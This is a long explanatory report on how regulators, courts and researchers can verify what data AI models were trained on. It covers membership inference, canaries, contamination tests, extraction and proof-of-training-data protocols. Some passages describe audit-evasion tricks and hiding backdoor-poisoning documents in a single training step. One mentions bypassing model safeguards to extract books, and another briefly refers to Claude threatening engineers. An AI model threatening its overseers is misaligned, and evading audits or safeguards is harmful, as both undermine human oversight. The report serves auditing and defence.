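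The New York Times and other newspapers searched OpenAI's data on two virtual machines, which are isolated computers simulated in software. In November 2024, their lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased the search results on one of the machines, after the lawyers and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the original folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could no longer use it to show where their articles had been used. The lawyers said they had no reason to believe the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a settings change that the newspapers had requested.

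Their lawyers argued that OpenAI was better placed to search its own data because it knows how it stores its files and has much more computing power. But if a developer does the searching, the other side has to trust its methods. It would be better for the developer to run searches designed by the other side's experts and to test them on documents known to be in the data. If a search missed those documents, both sides would know it was unreliable.

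In 2022, OpenAI deleted two collections of books, known as Books1 and Books2, before outsiders could inspect them. Authors suing the company suspected that the books came from pirate libraries, and the two sides fought over access to internal messages about the deletion. A US court can penalise a party that destroys evidence it has a duty to preserve, but that duty generally begins only when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable.

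Court inspection can make findings more reliable because each side can hire experts to examine the same data and has a strong incentive to find the other's mistakes. But the experts look for the plaintiffs' works, not for test questions or weapons research. Confidentiality orders can keep their findings from other scientists, and a settlement can end the case before anyone presents the evidence in public.

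### Answering questions about particular documents

Membership access would be enough for an author who wants to know whether a company used her novel. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University showed in 2023 how to build, with few resources, a service that checks whether a text is in an open dataset.

The tool uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that does not store the text itself. The index starts as a long row of zeros. Software splits the training data into short passages, calculates several positions in the row from each passage, and sets those positions to one. To look up a new passage, it calculates the positions in the same way. If any position is still zero, the passage is not in the index. If all are one, the passage is probably there, although other passages may have set those positions by coincidence.

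An index that stores ten bits per passage would wrongly report about 1% of absent passages as present. For a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, divided into passages of ten tokens, the index would take up about 1.25 terabytes. Any exact copy of at least 19 tokens would contain at least one whole indexed passage, wherever the divisions fell. A longer extract would contain several, which would be very unlikely to all be false matches.

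Such a service would suit authors better than scientists, because it would miss reworded text. It could also leak private information, because someone could submit a person's name with thousands of possible telephone numbers and see which one got a yes. The operator would need to identify users and limit their queries. An auditor would have to build the index from the real data or watch the developer do it, since the developer could easily leave out an embarrassing collection.

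### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

Questions that can be answered only from the text itself require a different arrangement. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already gives outside researchers a legal right to apply for confidential data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It does not cover AI models as such, but it is the closest legal precedent for research access to their training data.

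The European Commission (2025) explains that researchers can seek two kinds of data: what is publicly accessible on a platform, and, under stricter conditions, what is not. An application for non-public data goes through these steps:

1. The researcher applies through an official portal. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) explains that the application must demonstrate that the researcher meets the legal conditions. These include affiliation with a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding, adequate data security and a commitment to publish the results free of charge.
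2. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, assesses the application. A researcher may apply in her own country, but the regulator where the platform is established makes the final decision, as the text of the law in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* makes clear. For many of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
3. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.
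4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can object that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.
5. The researcher gets access through a programming interface or a secure computing environment. HAKOM's *Verified Researchers and Data Access* notes that the platform must also supply documentation, such as descriptions of the data's structure and logs of changes.
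6. The researcher analyses the data and publishes the results. Mondaq points out that the Irish regulator must keep overseeing the project and can end access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the regulator selects the researchers, but neither the regulator nor the platform has a general veto over publication. A platform can still influence a study beforehand by persuading the regulator to narrow the data researchers receive. If they work in a secure environment, whoever checks the files they want to take out could also delay or block an awkward result. The rules should let checkers withhold personal information, trade secrets and hazardous details, but not conclusions that embarrass the company. Researchers should be able to appeal a checker's decision to the regulator, which should have a deadline to rule.

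An earlier, voluntary project shows why control over access matters. Meta worked with outside academics to study the effect of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 US election. The academics had the final say over their papers, but Meta's employees handled the raw data. Michael Wagner, who observed the project independently, considered the research rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. Researchers who depend on a company's staff may not learn that a more revealing dataset exists.

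The DSA also has weaknesses. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access* notes that researchers can get access only to study systemic risks or how to reduce them, and that the meaning of "systemic risk" is still disputed. A similar test for AI training data could exclude research on why models learn grammar, or whether a benchmark score is inflated. The system is also new. Digital Watch's *EU advances DSA researcher access with platform roundtable* describes a meeting between regulators and platforms to support the first requests.

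The AI Act has no equivalent for ordinary researchers. Its scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The Commission may make the request only if the panel needs the information for its official tasks, so a university team with its own question has no right to apply.

### Applying the same procedure to training data

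Suppose a university team wants to know how many questions from a programming test, including reworded versions, are in a frontier model's training data. Under a law modelled on the DSA, the team would apply to a regulator, which would check the team's independence and the purpose of the study. If the developer objected that the search would reveal its mix of sources, the regulator could let the team see the number of matches but not the origin of each one.

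The team would write its search software using Olmo 3's public data, much as OpenSAFELY's users first write their code on artificial data. It would then send the software to a secure environment holding the developer's data. After staff had checked the results, the team could publish the number of duplicates, its error rates and its code, while the training data stayed private.

A developer or regulator could afford the computation. At the speed of Spiesberger and colleagues' similar search, preparing 40 terabytes of text would take about 59,000 GPU-hours and cost about $120,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Few university teams could pay that for one study, so a law would have to specify who pays. Later teams could reuse the prepared data.

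### Keeping the data long enough to check

None of this is possible if the developer has deleted the data. The EU's code of practice makes companies keep old versions of their technical documentation, but not their datasets, for ten years after a model's release. The Commission has five years after an offence ends to fine the provider. Requests for information and other investigative steps restart that period, up to a total of ten years. A developer could therefore lawfully discard data long before the AI Office runs out of time to investigate.

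Other laws can require developers to delete data. EU privacy law limits how long companies may keep personal information and gives people a right to have it erased in some circumstances. An EU copyright exception that developers rely on for data mining lets them keep copies only for as long as the mining requires. In settling Bartz v. Anthropic, the company agreed to destroy the pirated books it had downloaded, subject to any legal duty to preserve them.

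Users may also object to retention. In 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to erase. The order helped the newspapers suing OpenAI but alarmed people who had assumed their conversations were gone.

A retention law could require developers to store an encrypted snapshot of the data from each training stage for a fixed period under the control of an independent custodian. It would have to cover the instructions used to generate synthetic data and records of what the developer filtered out, because the final files do not show how the developer made them. It would also need an exception in privacy and copyright law. If someone won the right to have a document erased, the custodian could delete it and record its type, size and source. A few thousand deletions from billions of documents would hardly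 change an estimate of train-test overlap, but they could remove the evidence in a dispute about one author's book.

### Whether anyone can repeat the findings

The main scientific objection to confidential access is that readers cannot repeat a study whose data they cannot see. They have to trust the researchers and the company that supplied the data. Studies of patient records or tax returns have the same problem, since they rarely come with the underlying files. But other scientists can often look for the same effect in another country's records, whereas only one company holds the training data for GPT-6 Astra.

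Giving several independent teams access would help expose errors and questionable choices in the analysis. In a 2018 experiment, 29 research teams analysed the same football data to test whether referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. If only one team had seen the data, readers would not have known how much the answer depended on its methods. For important questions about training data, a regulator could approve two or more teams, forbid them to share results until all had finished, and publish every team's results.

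If a dataset is wrong from the start, any number of teams can analyse it and agree with one another without correcting the error. In 2021, Facebook admitted that data it had given researchers on how people used links omitted about half of its US users. An Italian researcher had noticed that the data did not match figures the company had published elsewhere. Such errors are a good reason to combine confidential access with public figures, and with technical proofs that link a dataset to the finished model.

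Publishing code and queries would let outsiders find mistakes without seeing the data. They could also run the code on Olmo 3's training data or another open dataset and see whether it behaved as described. If the code missed most of the reworded questions a critic had planted there, readers would know to distrust a low count of such questions in the frontier model's data. For hazardous biology, the queries might have to stay secret, but the regulator could let a competing team examine them.

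Preserving the datasets would let a later team repeat an analysis with better methods. A search today for exact copies of test questions might find few, while a future tool could find thousands of reworded ones in the same files. Without a frozen copy, nobody could tell whether a different result came from the new tool or from the developer's changes to the data.

Together, these measures would let approved scientists reproduce a count, a search or an estimate of how well a filter worked. They would help much less with testing claims about causes, such as Anthropic's explanation of why Claude threatened engineers, because retraining a frontier model is too expensive. A team could instead train smaller models on a sample of the real data in the secure environment, and a rival team could repeat those runs. The results would be better evidence than experiments on someone else's corpus.

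## Inferring training data from a finished model

An outsider with no access to the training data can look for traces of it in the finished model. Models tend to predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text they were not, and they sometimes reproduce training text word for word. Anyone who can query the model can test for these effects. Such tests can sometimes show that a developer used a particular text, but they can almost never rule it out.

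### Membership inference step by step

Membership inference means estimating from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. Researchers call items in the data members and all others non-members. A basic test works like this:

1. Compute the model's loss on the item. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. If every *p* were 0.2, the loss would be 1.61, and if every *p* were 0.3, it would be 1.20. A lower loss means the text was easier to predict.
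2. Compare the loss with a reference. A standard legal clause has a low loss in almost any model, so the tester subtracts a second model's loss on the same text. In this example, 1.20 minus 1.61 gives −0.41. Other tests use the loss on slightly altered copies, or how far a compression program can shrink the text.
3. Choose a threshold. The tester might count anything below −0.3 as a member.
4. Measure the errors on items whose status is known. The true positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags.

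Researchers often summarise the results as an AUC, the chance that the test rates a random member as more likely to be in the training data than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

False positives matter most when someone is making an accusation. If 100 of 10,000 articles were in the training data, a test with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1% would correctly flag 10 articles and wrongly flag 99.

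### Why early results were near chance

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five such tests on the fully open Pythia models. They took members and non-members from the same collection, so the groups did not differ in date or source. No test reached an AUC of 0.6 on any model, except on computer code. For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, comparing its losses on Wikipedia articles with those of a reference model gave an AUC of 0.579, and using its loss alone gave 0.516.

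They think the tests gave these results partly because developers usually train a large model on an enormous dataset only about once, so each document leaves a faint trace. In another group of models, the tests worked better the more often developers had repeated the data in training.

Documents also share a lot of text, which makes members and non-members harder to distinguish. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data also appeared in that data. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in a member, the tests often classified it as a non-member more confidently than they did actual non-members.

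Some earlier studies had reported much better results, but Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that these results gave no information about the models. They examined eight published test sets and beat the best reported result on each without using a model. One set, WikiMIA, takes its members from Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 and its non-members from pages from 2023 onward. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best published test caught 43.2% of members, while looking for dates in the text caught 52.3% and a simple classifier based on word counts caught 94.7%.

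Even a one-month gap can be enough to tell two groups of papers apart. Research papers posted in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as those posted in February to contain either "GPT-4" or a code from one conference's template.

The problem has persisted. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between members and non-members in most of the newer test sets it examined. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses one remedy. It repeats the test on a "blind" model trained on entirely different data and counts only accuracy above the blind model's result as evidence.

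### What stronger tests achieve

The strongest tests train many reference models, some with the item and some without, to learn how a model's loss on the item differs. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models in most tests. With one pass through the data, the AUC peaked at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and was 0.553 for the largest model. When they trained a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

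These results show that membership inference can beat chance on language models, but also that weak tests only partly explain its poor performance. Nobody outside a frontier developer could afford to train 128 comparable models, and *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) still describes the signals in large models as difficult to isolate.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an outsider cannot establish the false positive rate of a membership inference attack on a commercial model, because that would require training the same model again without the disputed item. Testing the attack on newer documents is a poor substitute because they differ in date and topic. Comparing documents from just before and just after the model's cutoff date reduces that difference, but the developer may have last collected data from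 that source long before the cutoff, and some developers add data from after it.

### Canaries that keep text out of training

Hausenloy and colleagues propose marking hazardous documents with canaries, the same kind of unique string that test designers use. Whoever writes such a document would add a random string and register it with a regulator. The regulator would privately tell developers about the string, and they would have to scan their data and exclude every document that contained it from training.

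Searching for exact strings takes little computation, even in a very large dataset, and would rarely remove an unmarked document by mistake. But it works only if authors take part, and it misses copies without the string. The register would be sensitive because anyone who obtained it could use it to search for hazardous documents. The regulator would need to check registrations, or publishers could mark ordinary articles as hazardous to keep them out of training.

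### Canaries that reveal use

A canary can also provide evidence that a developer trained on a document. Suppose a news site generates 1,000 random strings of the same form, picks one at random, and hides it in the code of an article's web page. When the developer releases a model, the site computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings and ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest.

If the developer did not train on the planted string, the lottery had no effect on the model, and the string is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming first. Some strings may be easier for the model to predict than others, but the lottery was no more likely to pick those. If the site counts a place in the top *k* of *N* strings as a positive result, the false positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. A place in the top ten would occur by luck 1% of the time.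 Two canaries from separate lotteries would both come first by luck once in a million times.

Zhang, Das and colleagues identify two conditions for this result. The choice of string must be truly random, and publishing the string must not influence other text in the training data. They illustrate the second condition by imagining that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained without her novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about Harry Potter. Other pages are unlikely to repeat a meaningless string that no reader sees.

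The site should also give the list and the lottery result to a third party before publication. Otherwise, it could choose the best-ranked string afterwards. Even with this safeguard, if 1,000 sites tested a model whose developer had used none of their pages, about one would find its string in first place, so 1 in 1,000 is not the probability that the developer is innocent. Anyone judging the evidence needs to know how many tests people ran, including the unsuccessful ones.

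A canary may leave no measurable trace because cleaning software deleted the hidden text or because one short string among trillions of tokens had too little effect. Repeating it on many pages makes it easier to detect, but also easier for software to remove as a duplicate. Even if the test succeeds, the developer may have taken the string from a copy of the page on another website.

Watermarks spread a similar signal through the text. A random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and software writes the text with slightly more green tokens than usual. A model trained on enough of this text will also produce more green tokens. Zhang, Das and colleagues cite evidence that testers can detect this with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. But 5% of a frontier model's data is far more than most publishers own, and many authors would object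 to software changing their words.

### Testing whole datasets

Weak signals from individual documents can add up to strong evidence. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference works on large language models only when the tester has many documents. Their method combines paragraph scores into a result for a document or a whole collection. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a wider move towards such tests as the signal from individual items has weakened.

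A simple calculation shows why this helps. An AUC of 0.55, about what Hayes and colleagues found for their largest model, means that the average scores of members and non-members differ by about 0.18 standard deviations, if both follow a bell curve. That is far too little to classify one document. For *n* independent documents in each group, the uncertainty in the difference between the averages is √(2/*n*) standard deviations:

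- With 100 documents in each group, the uncertainty is 0.14, so the difference could easily be luck.
- With 1,000, it is 0.045. The difference is then four times the uncertainty, which would happen by luck about once in 30,000 tries.

Using more documents reduces random error but not bias. If one group is newer than the other, a test on a large sample will detect the difference in date with high confidence. Some researchers have suggested comparing published articles with unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that final versions differ in quality from drafts, and that other websites may quote the final versions.

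Benchmark creators could avoid much of this problem by writing 2,000 questions and publishing a random 1,000. They could then compare the model's losses and accuracy on the two halves. A clear advantage on the public half would be good evidence of contamination, and the gap in accuracy would show how much contamination had raised the score.

### Testing for train-test overlap

Most existing benchmarks have no private half, but the order of their questions can serve a similar purpose. A model trained on a benchmark's public file may learn the order of the questions as well as their content. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability that a model gives to a file in its original order with the probability it gives to shuffled versions. If the questions have no natural order, a model that was not trained on the file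 should not systematically give the original order a higher probability.

In the simplest version, the tester shuffles the file 99 times. As in the canary test, the original order has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable of the 100 versions by luck. Stronger evidence would require a huge number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues instead split each file into 50 parts, compared the probability of each part's original order with the average for about 50 shuffles, and tested whether the original was consistently more probable.

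They tried this on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that they had trained on Wikipedia text and ten benchmarks, repeating some benchmarks more often than others. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the model had not been trained on the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Questions | Copies in training data | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1,000 | 1 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1,000 | 1 | 0.478 |
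| OpenbookQA | 500 | 1 | 0.462 |
| MNLI | 1,000 | 10 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 1,000 | 10 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |
| PIQA | 1,000 | 50 | Effectively zero |

The test could not reliably detect a single copy. It caught some benchmarks at two copies and became dependable at around four.

Oren and colleagues then tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Pythia and GPT-2 on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of widespread contamination. The lowest p-value for an individual benchmark file was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of science questions. They considered this borderline because they had made so many comparisons.

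*MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same test on multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in all but one of the models it examined. Some of these results may be false positives. One of the benchmarks, XQuAD, has several questions about each passage, so even a model that was not trained on it may assign a higher probability to the original order than to a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues suspected a similar problem in at least 14 of the files that make up MMLU, a large test of general knowledge. They recommend that benchmark creators shuffle their questions before publishing them and disclose that they did.

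The test detects only copies of the file in its original order. It would miss reworded questions such as those Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data, and a developer could defeat it by shuffling the questions before training.

### Extracting training text

Extraction, which means getting a model to reproduce part of its training data, can provide much more persuasive evidence than a small difference in loss. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get around the safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each model, so these figures can't be used to rank the models.

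Most of the extraction experiments on eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less of the text. A low figure does not mean that the developer left the book out of the training data, because models memorise only some of that data and may not reproduce even what they have memorised. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well membership inference worked on it, so one method may detect a text that the other misses.

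Short matches are weak evidence because a capable model can produce common phrases without having memorised them from a particular book. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) says researchers usually require matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Cooper criticises a paper that reported recovering up to 90% of some books by counting matches as short as five words. The paper's method could generate about 100 times as much text as the book contained, and its prompts included detailed plot summaries that might have given away some of the wording. Cooper wrote the critique after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about using the paper in copyright cases.

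Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose checking extraction results by running the same procedure on similar text that could not have been in the training data. They gave OLMo 2 the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data and 1.84% of passages written later. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives.

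They also repeated a published method that searches for a prompt that will make a model produce a chosen sentence. The method got Llama 2 to produce a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also something a basketball player said in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

Their formal test scores a suspected passage and *N* comparison passages by the probability the model assigns to each. If *m* comparison passages score at least as high as the suspected one, the p-value is (1 + *m*)/(*N* + 1). If none of 999 comparison passages scores as high, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. This is like the canary test but with real passages instead of random strings, so the result is only as reliable as the match between the suspected passage and the comparison passages.

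The test can detect memorised passages that a model would almost never produce. For books, Cooper and colleagues could set the detection threshold as low as a probability of 10⁻²⁷ for a 50-token passage in Llama 3.1 70B. But the tester needs the model's probabilities, and closed interfaces may provide only text, as the four commercial models did for Ahmed and colleagues. Without probabilities, testers cannot use the loss, canary-ranking or question-order tests in their standard forms. A publisher could still test for a random nine-digit canary by asking the model to complete the sentence containing it, because a single guess would have only a one-in-a-billion chance of being right.

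A model can also reproduce a long passage without having been trained on an exact copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted passages that a model could complete word for word from the training data, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Some had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and others followed simple patterns such as counting. When the researchers also removed partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%.

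Researchers have built training data that taught models to complete chosen texts without containing any sequence long enough to count as a match with those texts. A developer could do the same and truthfully say that a search for exact copies found nothing. A law that prohibits training on a document would therefore need to specify whether fragments and close paraphrases count.

### Which claims the tests can support

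| Claim | What a test on the finished model can show |
|---|---|
| The developer trained on this web page or a copy of it | Strong evidence, if the owner planted a random canary beforehand |
| The developer trained on this novel | Strong evidence, if the model reproduces long, distinctive passages that were not in the prompt |
| The developer trained on this newspaper's archive | Good evidence, if a closely matched set of unused articles exists |
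| This benchmark was in the training data | Good evidence for repeated copies in the original order, and little for a single or reworded copy |
| The developer got the text from a pirate website | Nothing about the source |
| The developer did not use this document | No proof, whatever the result |

Scientists can use these tests to identify benchmark scores they should not trust, but a negative result does not mean a score is sound. They can also compare models by testing them the same way, provided they can get probabilities from each one.

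A regulator could use a positive result as a reason to demand records. If a canary test suggested that a developer had used a dataset missing from its public summary, the AI Office could ask about it under Article 91. The Office can also request a model's weights, which would let it calculate every probability and run better tests than the public can. Other facts about training data leave no trace in the model. Shen and colleagues point out that querying a model can't reveal whether people consented to the use of their data or what the developer paid its data workers.

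Ordinary membership inference would be vulnerable to challenge in court. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that such tests often flag items that only resemble the training data. A company accused of using someone's data could show the judge how often this happens. Zhang, Das and colleagues are similarly sceptical of the evidence from authors who cited ChatGPT's summaries of their books in a case against OpenAI, because a model could learn a plot from Wikipedia.

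Long extracts are more persuasive and may affect the legal outcome. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in two US copyright cases, against Anthropic and Meta, did not show that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Both judges found that training can be fair use, with limitations. In a case against OpenAI, a German court ruled that both the text memorised inside a model and the text it produces can be infringing copies. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026.

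These tests are least useful for checking that a developer removed hazardous material. If a model completes long passages from a virology paper that the developer said it had filtered out, the filter probably missed at least one copy. If the model cannot complete them, the filter may have worked, or the developer may have trained the model on the paper only once, resulting in too little memorization to detect.

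## Proving which data a model was trained on

A cooperating developer can provide much stronger evidence about its training data than outsiders can get from the finished model. It can publish a fingerprint of the data before training, keep records of the training run, and let an auditor compare the two. The hard part is showing that the model was trained on this data and no other.

### Commitments and hash trees

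A cryptographic commitment is a short published code that ties its publisher to a specific dataset without revealing the data. The code comes from a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. The same file always gives the same number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same number.

Developers can combine hashes in a tree, which lets them prove facts about one document without showing the others. Suppose a dataset has four documents, A to D, with hashes 12, 45, 30 and 71. In this toy version, the rule for combining two hashes is to multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits:

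- A and B give 3 × 12 + 7 × 45 = 351, so their combined hash is 51.
- C and D give 3 × 30 + 7 × 71 = 587, so their combined hash is 87.
- The two halves give 3 × 51 + 7 × 87 = 762, so the hash of the whole dataset, called the root, is 62.

The developer publishes only the root. To prove later that document C is in the dataset, it gives an auditor the document and the numbers 71 and 51. The auditor hashes C to get 30, combines 30 with 71 to get 87, and combines 51 with 87 to get 62. If the developer had altered C so that its hash became 31, the root would have been 83.

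Real hashes are usually 256 bits long, so a developer could not find a substitute document by trial and error. In a dataset of 10 billion documents, the proof for one document needs only 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

If the developer sorts the documents by hash and an auditor confirms the order, the developer can also prove that a document is absent by showing two neighbouring hashes that the document's hash would fall between. This could confirm that a filtered dataset does not contain an exact copy of a particular virology paper, but it would not rule out altered copies, because changing even a comma changes the hash.

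A commitment shows that the dataset has not changed since publication. It does not show that anyone trained a model on it.

### The proof-of-training-data protocol

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, define a proof of training data as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. The verifier could simply repeat the training, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. The paper proposes a cheaper procedure:

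1. The developer hashes every document, joins the hashes to a number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed.
2. The seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of the documents.
3. The developer trains the model and regularly saves checkpoints.
4. It gives the verifier a training record, which contains the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
5. The verifier recomputes the seed and checks the initial weights and the order.
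6. For each segment of training between two checkpoints, the verifier tests whether the model learned from the documents listed for that segment.
7. The verifier reruns any segment that looks suspicious.

Without the seed, a developer could work backwards from the finished model, either by choosing "random" initial weights that were already close to the final ones or by writing artificial documents that pushed the weights in a chosen direction. Either method could produce a false record that a rerun would not expose. With the seed, changing a single character in the dataset changes the initial weights and the order of the documents. The developer also cannot tailor a document to the weights the model will have when it trains on that document, because the developer does not know the order until the dataset is final.

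#### The memorisation test

The test in step 6 relies on a model's short-term memory. Choi and colleagues measure memorisation of a document as the model's average loss on held-out documents minus its loss on that document. If the average held-out loss stays at 3.0 during a segment while the loss on one training document falls from 3.0 to 2.8, memorisation of that document rises from 0 to 0.2.

In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, average memorisation of the documents in a training segment peaked at the next checkpoint and then faded. The verifier can test documents just after the model trained on them, which is a big advantage over an outsider who sees only the finished model. Testing about 1% of the documents is enough.

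The verifier can use the same measurements to detect whether a developer skipped some of the documents it listed. The verifier first finds the 10% of held-out documents whose memorisation rose least during the segment. If the developer trained on everything it listed, perhaps only 1% of the listed documents would score that low. If it skipped half of them, 5.5% would (0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10%). The verifier would then divide 5.5% by 10% and conclude that the developer skipped at most 55% of the documents.

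To rerun a segment, the verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the listed documents, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Rounding differences between machines prevent an exact match, so the verifier accepts a gap that is small relative to how far the weights moved.

#### The attacks and the results

Choi and colleagues tried several ways of cheating with a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, trained on 8.8 billion tokens.

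| Attack | What the developer does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the checkpoints of two separate runs, to hide the data used early in the second | The weights jumped at the join, and the model had no memory of the documents listed before it |
| Interpolation | Fills the gap between two checkpoints with weighted averages | The loss looked normal, but the expected memorisation was missing |
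| Subtraction | Skips 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's documents | The test consistently distinguished even small omissions from honest training |
| Addition | Secretly adds 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% more of a different kind | The memorisation test found nothing, but the weights moved unusually far |

Running the tests on every segment would take about 1.3% of the computing power used for training, not counting reruns.

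The protocol is weakest against secret additions to the training data, which matter most for safety and copyright. A verifier can't test for documents it doesn't know about, and a modest addition to a few segments would not change the weights enough to be noticed. Choi and colleagues say the protocol cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. A developer might also hide an addition by briefly training with smaller steps than it reported.

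The protocol does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training examples during training and the developer can't hash them in advance. The developer can still hash synthetic text that an earlier model generated before training began. The largest model in the experiments had a billion parameters. Memorisation was clearer in larger models but appeared weaker near the end of training.

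The verifier also has to see the data and the weights, which frontier developers guard closely. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer could hand over only hashes and supply the matching files on a secure cluster during the check.

### How many segments to check

Rerunning training is the most reliable check but also the most expensive, so an auditor can rerun only a sample of the segments. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the auditor picks *k* at random, the chance that all *k* are honest is (1 − *f*)^*k*. The auditor therefore detects the fraud with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

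| Share of segments that are false | Chance of detection with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

These figures assume that every check of a false segment exposes it. If a check exposes a false segment only half the time, 300 checks have a 78% chance of detecting fraud in 1% of segments, instead of 95%. The auditor must also choose the segments after the developer has committed to its record, or the developer could falsify only segments it knows won't be checked.

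Checking a few random steps is very unlikely to catch a single false one, because the chance of finding it equals the share of steps checked. Gensyn's OPEN-1B, the small model whose training outsiders can replay exactly, took 80,957 training steps. An auditor who replayed 300 of them would have a 0.4% chance of finding a single false step. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to replay 95% of the steps.

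This is a serious weakness because a small amount of data can matter. In Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments, about 250 planted documents were enough to create a simple backdoor. If a developer scattered 250 documents over 250 steps of a 100,000-step run, an auditor making 1,000 checks would have a 92% chance of finding at least one of those steps. If the developer put them all in one step, the chance would fall to 1%. One step could easily hold them all, since each step of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run used 491,520 tokens. The model might not retain documents used in only one step, but an auditor could not count on that.

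### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a training step on documents from its committed dataset turned one committed set of weights into the next. The verifier would not see the documents or the weights.

The developer's software first rewrites the training step as a huge set of equations. The verifier then tests them with random challenges. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes a method called sumcheck, which suits the long sums that make up most of a neural network's computation. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A developer that lied about the total would almost certainly fail to answer every random challenge consistently. For functions that are awkward to write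 as equations, the developer proves that each input-output pair is in a table of correct pairs.

Checking such a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing it is extremely slow. AI chips are fast because they use approximate, low-precision arithmetic, but the proofs need exact arithmetic, sometimes with numbers 256 bits long. The proof must also account for every intermediate result. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one fine-tuning step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the work fits on one chip only because the software handles one layer at a time.

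The table gives proving times reported by Xia and colleagues and in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The systems ran on different hardware, so the times are only a rough guide.

| System | What it proves | Model size | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million parameters | 328 seconds |
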